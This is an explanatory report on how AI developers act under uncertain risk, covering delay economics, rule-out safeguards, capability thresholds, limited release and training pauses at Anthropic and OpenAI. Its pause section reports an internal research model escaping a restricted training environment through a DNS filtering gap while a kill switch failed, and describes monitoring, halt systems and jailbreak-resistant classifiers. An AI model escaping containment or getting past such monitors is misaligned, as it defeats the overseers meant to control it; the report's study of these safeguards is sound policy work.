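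The investor stops accepting the if-then commitment once a harmless model has more than about a 39% chance of setting off a false alarm. A wide buffer makes false alarms more likely, and if the test can no longer clear any model, the company delays every time. The commitment is then the same as an ordinary precaution, which the investor refuses.

Parties who agree on a small measure may still disagree on a larger one. A year-long pause that cost 15 and prevented 90% of the harm would be worth 21 to the official, slightly more than the six-week delay, but −10.5 to the engineer.

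### The value of what people learn

The condition so far counts only the harm that a delay prevents. A delay also gives people time to learn, and if *V* is the value of what they learn, the condition becomes *p* × *e* × *H* + *V* > *C*. What they learn has value here only if it could change what somebody does next.

Dario Amodei used to reject calls for a slowdown on roughly this ground. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls asking what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels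 could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. On this view, *V* was close to zero in 2023 and is large now.

People who think a model is harmless can also gain from testing it. Suppose the company must keep safeguards costing 5 on the model unless somebody shows that it doesn't need them. The investor is 99% sure that the model is harmless and thinks that, if it is, six weeks of testing would have a one-in-five chance of convincing everyone. The expected saving is 0.99 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.99. Adding the 0.5 from before gives 1.49, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the investor accepts.

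That depends on someone having a plan for how to use the six weeks. If the company runs no new tests, *V* is zero. The parties also need to say beforehand which results would change their minds, because otherwise the investor and the official can each read the same ambiguous result as support for their own view.

### When a rival carries on

A developer's costs also depend on what its competitors do. Suppose two developers, A and B, both put the danger at 5%. If both delay, each gets the engineer's 1.5. If only one delays, the other's model can still cause most of the harm. The delay then prevents only 10% of the harm, which is worth 0.5 to each developer. The developer that delays also bears the delay's cost of 1 and loses business worth 0.8 to its rival. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

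| | B delays | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 1.5, 1.5 | −1.3, 1.3 |
| **A carries on** | 1.3, −1.3 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to delay, A does better by delaying too (1.5 against 1.3). If A expects B to carry on, A does better by carrying on (0 against −1.3). Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both developers prefer the outcome in which both delay, but neither wants to delay alone. With these numbers, A needs to be about 87% sure that B will delay before delaying has the higher expected payoff. This is why it matters that developers make safety decisions without knowing their rivals' standards, as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* complains.

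If the business at stake were worth more than 1, each developer would do better by carrying on whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing the rival's plans would not solve it. The developers would need a penalty for carrying on, or a law. Nobody has good figures for how much business a delay moves between AI companies, so it is hard to tell which game they are in. The answer probably depends on how long the delay lasts.

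A developer that is worried enough will act alone. In this example, delaying alone is worthwhile above a probability of 18%, compared with 2% when both delay. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, which it says really hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic's pretraining delay show that companies will give up something. But these measures lasted only weeks, so they are weak evidence about what a company would do if caution meant a year's delay.

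The calculation also assumes that a developer cares about all the harm, including harm to strangers. If it counts only a tenth of that harm, perhaps the part it would suffer through lawsuits and lost customers, the bar for delaying together rises from 2% to 20%. Two companies could then be perfectly informed about each other and still continue when the public would want them to stop.

To address competition, Karnofsky proposed an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitments if someone who doesn't follow them is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's policy had such a clause until the 2026 rewrite. As GovAI describes the change, Anthropic used to commit to strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, and it now commits to weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

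In an assurance problem, if every developer waits for another to go first, all of them stay in the bottom-right corner of the table. Anthropic has partly addressed this by promising to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards at comparable cost. A rival that believes the promise can go first with less fear of being left alone. GovAI worries that other companies could instead use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

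Caution can also bring commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If this reduced the net business lost by delaying alone from 0.8 to 0.3, A would need to be only 53% sure of B. However, the account comes from Anthropic's chief executive and reflects well on the company. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that such a company speeds up the whole field.

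### Agreeing on a practice for different reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized agreements". He argues that courts can function despite disagreement about basic values because people often agree on a particular case, and on a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper questions. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because a rare plant might yield a medicine. Similarly, people can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense, and that it applies to a particular driver, without sharing a theory of punishment.

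Sunstein distinguishes this from agreeing on a principle and disagreeing about cases. Legislators often require regulation to be "feasible" or to leave "a margin of safety". The agency that applies the law then has to work out what they meant, so people who had no part in the agreement make much of the decision.

Capability thresholds are mostly agreements on a principle. Almost everyone accepts that a model which could "significantly help" a novice make a biological weapon needs strong safeguards, but people disagree about what counts as significant help. Anthropic's 14-day wait before staff use a new model for research is a more specific rule, and anyone with access to the records can check it by counting the days.

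Amodei's September essay drew both loose agreement and agreement on a specific measure. Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX both endorsed "pacing" the frontier. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei wanted limits on the rate of progress, so he and Musk agreed on little more than the word. Altman also said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, a much more specific commitment that outsiders can check.

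In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) advises people who are stuck on an abstraction to move to something more particular. Developers who can't agree on whether a model is dangerous might still agree on whether it should have internet access during training.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI policy, where people worried about present harms and people worried about far more powerful future systems often treat each other as rivals. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They acknowledge that both conditions are open to dispute.

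An agreement between parties who dispute the threshold can be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, like a promise to develop AI responsibly. It can also break down unexpectedly because the parties never examined why they agreed. For example, some supporters of a six-week delay may only want better security, while others want no next model at all. These groups will disagree once the security work is finished, so it is better to write down in advance what happens then.

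### Objections to acting before the dispute is settled

Precaution also has risks. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, people will die because of delays to AI. A delay can also let a more careless developer take the lead, in which case *e* could be negative and the measure would do harm even apart from its other drawbacks.

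These losses count heavily against long or one-sided pauses, but much less against a few weeks of security work or an outside evaluator, neither of which has to delay a cure for long. Waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, notes that some people want AI development to wait until risk management is mature, while others want regulation to wait until then. He finds neither option attractive because that could take decades.

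The numbers are also guesses. Nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of an accident because they study a limited set of failures, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. AI's risks are much broader and vaguer, and the models that cause the most concern don't exist yet. Karnofsky thinks well-grounded figures for AI-assisted weapons may be unavailable until clearly dangerous systems exist, by which time the danger may already be considerable.

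The usual reply, that the parties only need to know which side of the line they are on, works better for *p* than for *e*. Everyone who puts *p* above 2% gives the same answer, but that 2% threshold assumes six weeks of security work would prevent 50% of the harm. If the work prevented only 2%, the break-even probability would be 50%, and even the official would refuse. People argue much more about how likely catastrophe is than about how much a given measure would reduce the harm, although a mistake about the second can matter more. Karnofsky proposes treating early measures as rough first versions, to be tried and revised quickly, which is reasonable as long as somebody checks whether they are working.

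A weak measure may also displace a stronger one. Stix and Maas warn that an early agreement on one policy can cut short the discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to go public.

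Whether the official in the example should worry about this depends on how good the weak measure is. The six-week delay is worth 19 to the official and the year-long pause 21. If accepting the delay ruled out the pause, the official should hold out only if more than 90% sure of getting the pause. If the weak measure were instead a gesture that costs 0.2 and prevents 5% of the harm, the engineer would still accept it. But the gesture would be worth only 1.8 to the official, who should hold out given even a 9% chance of the pause. The measures most likely to displace something better are low-cost, popular ones that achieve very little.

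Amodei replies, in a quote in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that laws take time and AI is moving quickly, so companies should set voluntary standards in parallel. The laws that built on company frameworks lend this some support, but they may be weaker than they would have been without those frameworks. Karnofsky himself argues that developers should face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves.

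Finally, temporary rules can outlast their planned end. Once a regulator has staff to run a rule and companies have paid to comply, ending it takes effort, and no official wants to have lifted a restriction just before a disaster. Suppose a longer delay would cost ten times as much as the six-week delay the engineer was happy with, and prevent no additional harm. The engineer should then refuse the measure if the chance of the longer delay is more than one in six. Having the measure expire automatically unless someone decides to renew it can keep the engineer's agreement, but the official then has reason to worry that it will lapse while the danger remains.

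The official's worry applies better to companies' voluntary measures. OpenAI's summer pause lasted two weeks, and no model had yet required Anthropic to pause when it withdrew its general promise to do so. When a developer can end a measure at will, the greater risk is that the measure ends too soon.

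## What does a developer do when it cannot rule a dangerous capability out?

A developer that cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous capability can apply safeguards as if the model had it, until better evidence arrives. This is the rule-out standard. Under the opposite approach, rule-in, the developer applies safeguards only after someone has shown that the model has the capability.

The difference between rule-in and rule-out matters most when the evidence is thin. The trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from AI models, but its results were compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chances of success. A developer could have cited that trial as a reason to drop its biological safeguards under rule-in, but not under rule-out. Rule-in also gives developers an incentive to test carelessly, because a small, careless test rarely proves that a model is dangerous. Under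 rule-out, a developer that tests carelessly has to keep its safeguards.

### From a test result to a safeguard

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer tests the model, preferably in a version without safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.
2. The developer compares the result with a warning level, which it has set some way below the capability threshold.
3. A result under the warning level clears the model until the next test. With a result at or above it, the developer can no longer exclude the capability.
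4. The developer applies the safeguards that the threshold calls for, without deciding whether the model has crossed it.
5. The developer keeps studying the model, and may lift the safeguards if the model turns out to be below the threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy in 2025 required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

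How far is sufficient depends on how much models can improve before anyone tests again. Suppose a measured ability doubles every *d* months and the developer tests every *t* months. An ability just under the warning level *W* today will be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as large at the next test. To keep it below the threshold *T* until then, the developer needs

$$W \le \frac{T}{2^{t/d}}$$

If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months and tests are two months apart, the warning level must be the threshold divided by about 1.4. For a threshold of completing tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the warning level would be about 28 hours. A model that managed 27 hours would pass, and its successor would reach about 38 hours by the next test.

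| Ability doubles every | Tests 1 month apart | Tests 2 months apart | Tests 6 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Safeguards also take time to build. If a developer starts building only when a test triggers the warning, and the work takes four months, the margin has to cover six months of progress instead of two, and the factor rises from 1.4 to 2.8. A developer that builds the safeguards in advance can use the smaller margin. This caution is only a small burden, because with steady growth the safeguards are in place at most two months before they are needed.

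The weak point is *d*, which the developer has to estimate from earlier models. If the doubling time fell to two months without anyone noticing, the 27-hour model's successor would reach 54 hours and cross the threshold. Many dangerous abilities also have no scale on which doubling is meaningful. For example, a panel can rate a model's help with a weapon at 2 out of 4, but a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much help as a rating of 2.

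Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets "alert thresholds", which are scores on early-warning tests chosen so that a model should not reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. Its 2024 framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning (further training after pretraining). If abilities doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, so the alert threshold would need a margin of about that size. When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, Google sped up its work on safeguards but did not treat the model as having reached the critical level. An alert at Google was therefore a signal to prepare safeguards, whereas Anthropic's rule required them to be in place.

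### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic applied its rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, without having determined that the model required them. Earlier models had ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 aims to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. In a later post, Anthropic explained that because its models' test results were improving, it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best models would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop weapons. The company did rule out a need for anything stronger than ASL-3, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

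Anthropic could act quickly because it had begun preparing the protections while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. Classifiers screened what users typed and what the model answered for extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards on question after question. Anthropic deliberately kept the protections narrow and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

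One of Anthropic's more than 100 security controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes copying them slow, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (invented figures), a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them.

A precaution works only where the developer has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. Outsiders learned of the gap from Anthropic's risk report in August 2026, four months after it closed.

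OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI nevertheless treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had done so. On one set of ten difficult biology questions, the agent averaged 4 correct answers, compared with 1.5 for its predecessor, o3. Ten questions provide only weak evidence, but under a rule-out standard a developer applies safeguards without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI made the same decision for the reasoning model in GPT-5.

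The safeguards were harder to assess. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its "High" security controls in place, and argued that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it had. The rule-out standard determines when a developer must act, but a developer that can define the safeguards loosely can meet it with little effort.

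### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

By late 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping novices with known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the tests behind these decisions in the most detail. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this field.

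Anthropic's automated tests can no longer show that a model falls below the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The only lower result came from a test of designing DNA that evades the screening at gene synthesis companies, where Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. Sixteen months after Opus 4, the company still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and it still treated its models as if they did.

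The rule-out standard should work this way, except for the fifth step. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of a testing team's time, but it can make a precaution permanent without anyone deciding that it should be, because nobody is still trying to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold.

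Assessing CB-2 depends much more on human judgement. Experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

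The crop exercise suggests that a model can at least partly replace scarce expertise. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, because the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic applied expanded biology safeguards anyway, as it had for Mythos 5 in June. It had written that the CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

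*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why such decisions lean towards "not crossed". No company can run the real experiment, so an assessor needs indirect evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one missing or doubtful step to conclude that it hasn't. This can happen without bad faith. The essay proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 based on things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how often a person has to correct it. The company would commit to these levels before seeing the results.

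Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's graders, who estimated that the reports participants produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had already announced a warning level of 12 working days, this result would have exceeded it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a feasibility trigger set at 5 would not have been reached. Someone still has to choose which steps count and how much progress on each is too much, and the essay leaves that choice to specialists.

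Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic has never made clear which result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. If someone found a way around the models' poor judgement, for instance by adding a second program to check a model's plans, the combined system could become much more capable between two rounds of testing. Expert exercises are slow and expensive, so the rounds can't be very close together, and a margin based on steady growth gives little protection against a sudden jump between them.

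### Could Anthropic rule out a doubling of research speed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number, which makes the choice of standard easier to see. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of the company's research progress. Anthropic concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not do this. Mowshowitz cites a central estimate of 1.88 for the overall speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The figure was 2 or more in 32 of 100 statistical re-estimates.

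The model passes under rule-in, because 1.88 is below 2, but fails under rule-out, because the interval includes 2. Only AI's share of the acceleration counts towards the threshold, so the chance that Anthropic was over the threshold is smaller than 32 in 100, but still too large to dismiss. Anthropic had been cautious about biology, where the evidence was vague, but relied on something much closer to a best guess for AI research, where it had numbers.

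Anthropic dropped this position the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, when it updated the filing for its stock market listing to state that it had met the threshold, because the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects from future models. In an outside review in the spring, METR had already agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was low, but judged the evidence in the company's report inadequate to support it.

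### Limited release

A developer can restrict who may use a model, instead of using classifiers to restrict what it will do for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum calls this access control and lists it among its members' practices. It includes checking users' identities, offering different levels of access, and releasing a model in stages.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown security holes in nearly all major software. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes the model as the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

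No capability threshold forced Anthropic to limit the release. According to a summary of the model's system card (hugobowne, *Section 1*), Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk from new biological weapons would be low even with a public release, and that the model had not crossed the research threshold. The concern was cyberattacks, which are not among the core threats in Anthropic's risk reports. Limited release was useful here because it did not require anyone to have written the right threshold beforehand.

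The restriction then loosened in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview goes only to Project Glasswing's partners |
| June | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing's partners get the same model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5 |
| August | Fable 5 blocks about 85% fewer biology requests |
| September | Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 for biology or cybersecurity |

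Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Its solution was to separate the safeguards from the model. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but when Fable's classifiers block a request, an older and less capable Claude model answers it. Anthropic did not control the whole timetable. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #167* that the White House blocked one expansion of Mythos access in the spring.

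The head start seems to have been useful. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as finding fewer and subtler bugs after each round of work with successive Claude models. But he reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding them. Defenders still had vulnerabilities to fix, so it is unclear how long such a head start should last. The head start also shrinks whenever a competitor releases a similar model.

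Defenders against biological threats have no equivalent of a software update that they can send out within days, so restricting access to a model does little more than give the developer time to improve its safeguards. Restricting access also doesn't protect against theft of the weights or against what the model does inside the company, because the unrestricted version exists from the day training ends.

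### Loosening the safeguards

Precaution burdens honest users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks all work on toxins also blocks that kind of research. People who intend harm know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, mainly to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 then blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If nothing else changed in between, the two cuts leave about 9% of the original blocks. Anthropic considers the newest safeguards as robust as the previous ones.

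Nobody can confirm that from the number of blocks. Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It blocks about 50,090 requests. A new classifier that still catches 95 but wrongly blocks 85% fewer requests blocks about 7,590. One that wrongly blocks equally few but catches only 60 malicious requests blocks about 7,560. In either case, the developer would announce a cut of about 85%. To tell the two apart, somebody has to attack the classifiers before and after the change and publish how often the attacks succeed.

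This kind of loosening can be consistent with the rule-out standard, because the developer still treats the model as dangerous and has only become better at recognising dangerous requests. Changing the threshold, by contrast, can let a model pass without any new evidence about it.

### Rewriting the thresholds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons among the changes since its previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the research wording acceptable but worries about the biological threshold, which now covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. A model that made such experts unnecessary in some other way might not meet it.

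Anthropic defends its revisions by arguing that the science did not develop as its first policy assumed. Tests have not clearly separated safe models from dangerous ones, and companies may spend a long time in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its policy therefore now calls for an argument about the actual risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He reads the new document as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time, so relying on it depends entirely on trusting the company.

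His later view is more mixed. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model technically crosses it, and to act cautiously if an obviously risky model technically doesn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision that depends on it is pending, even if keeping the rule has real drawbacks. A simple way to do this, while still letting companies correct bad rules, would be to apply a revised threshold only to models whose testing starts after the revision is public.

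A commitment can also weaken through a clause about competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

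The reasoning is that holding back protects nobody if the same help is available elsewhere. This is sound when the competitor's model is as capable and as easy to use. It is weaker if the competitor has few users or its model is slightly worse, because a second unprotected model then gives attackers something they didn't have. OpenAI's last two conditions address this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

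Anthropic's commitments now work the other way and become stricter if competitors match them or if the company has a clear lead. A careless release by a third developer could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its requirements while Anthropic's stayed the same. However, Anthropic's minimum commitments are lower to begin with. Mowshowitz reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford would regard the experiment in voluntary self-governance as largely a failure if Anthropic, even while ahead, does not meet the standards it recommends for the whole industry.

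## How do pauses and waiting periods work without an agreed threshold?

A waiting period with a fixed length, such as 14 days, begins whatever the tests show, so nobody has to decide first whether the model has a dangerous capability, and nobody can dispute when the period has ended. Under the if-then commitments that Karnofsky proposed, a developer adds no safeguards until somebody decides that the model has such a capability. That decision can be delayed, because Anthropic and its critics can argue for months about whether a model could replace a scarce expert.

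The parties still have to agree on which models the rule covers, which activity stops, and what must happen before it starts again. If a developer can define these terms loosely, it can follow the rule while barely slowing down.

### Designing a waiting period

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the most detailed design. A developer could use a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, only for safety testing until a set number of days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor would notice if the developer later swapped in a different version. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together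 or during long tasks.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Someone still has to measure capability and decide what "substantially" means, but this is easier than deciding where danger begins, because the developer compares two of its own models on the same tests. A mistake also does less harm, since a borderline model only waits a few days unnecessarily. A developer can't avoid the rule by improving in small steps. If the trigger were five points on a capabilities index and each new model gained two, the third would be six points above the last model that waited, so the rule would cover it.

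Training could continue during the wait. If it had to stop, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods, so the next run might produce a larger jump in capability.

When a waiting period starts matters as much as how many days it lasts. If it starts with an early checkpoint that resembles the final model, a 14-day wait could be over before training ends. If it starts with the final version, the tests cover the model people will use, but every later correction restarts the wait. annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a developer needs a corrected model to stop a harmful one.

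### OpenAI's two pauses

A threshold played a part in OpenAI's first pause, which the company announced on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two causes: the attack on Hugging Face in July and early evidence that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety.

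OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it made the announcement, while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI made two main changes. It put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by a model, so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the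 activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

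The second pause could be justified without a capability threshold because the model had already done something it was not supposed to be able to do. It is easier to agree that an incident has happened than that a model has a particular capability, but a pause triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent that incident.

By November, OpenAI had disconnected the computers it uses for frontier training from the live internet and had teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out. A central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company's account groups together the changes made since July, so it is hard to tell which were in place when training restarted.

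### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic postponed an earlier stage, pretraining, from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the security of the weights and the next model's alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move more staff to security and monitoring, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number does not show how serious the issues were, how many remain, or how many Anthropic would have fixed without the delay.

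The delay covers only pretraining, so Anthropic can continue reinforcement learning on its existing models, use them for research and sell them. This limits what the delay can achieve, because reinforcement learning alone can make models much more capable. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the middle of the delay, but has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

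Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

The exemption makes sense, since people need to use the new model to study it, but safety research and capabilities research overlap. Stopping a model from cheating on programming tasks, for example, makes it both safer and better at programming, and Anthropic decides for itself which kind of research this is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs use the new model.

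Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer, as one of five principles for legislation. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report on the essay, a developer would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period considerably. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a reaction going without letting it run away.

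### When can work restart?

A pause that ends on a fixed date is easy to apply, but the date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem. A condition can instead tie the pause to the problem, but somebody has to judge whether the developer has met it. In 2026 the developer usually made that judgement, and it was losing business while it waited. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic's condition for starting pretraining in January is just as loose, because Anthropic itself judges whether progress is satisfactory.

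The escape on 20 September shows the weakness of such conditions. It came less than five weeks after OpenAI described new network controls that it had started but not finished putting in place. OpenAI was apparently confident enough to restart some training, but the controls still had a gap.

A developer could make its condition for resuming much firmer by naming a test in advance. For example, OpenAI could promise to resume only after its strongest models had tried for two weeks to reach the internet and failed. It already runs such tests, so the extra cost would be small, and an outside evaluator could confirm the result. Naming the test in advance would stop the company from lowering its standard as the pause became more expensive, though passing it would not prove that the system was secure.

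The best arrangement is probably to require both a minimum waiting period and a completed test before a developer can restart. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period comes closest, because it would last at least 60 to 90 days and an agency, rather than the company, could then extend it.

### How much does a wait slow research?

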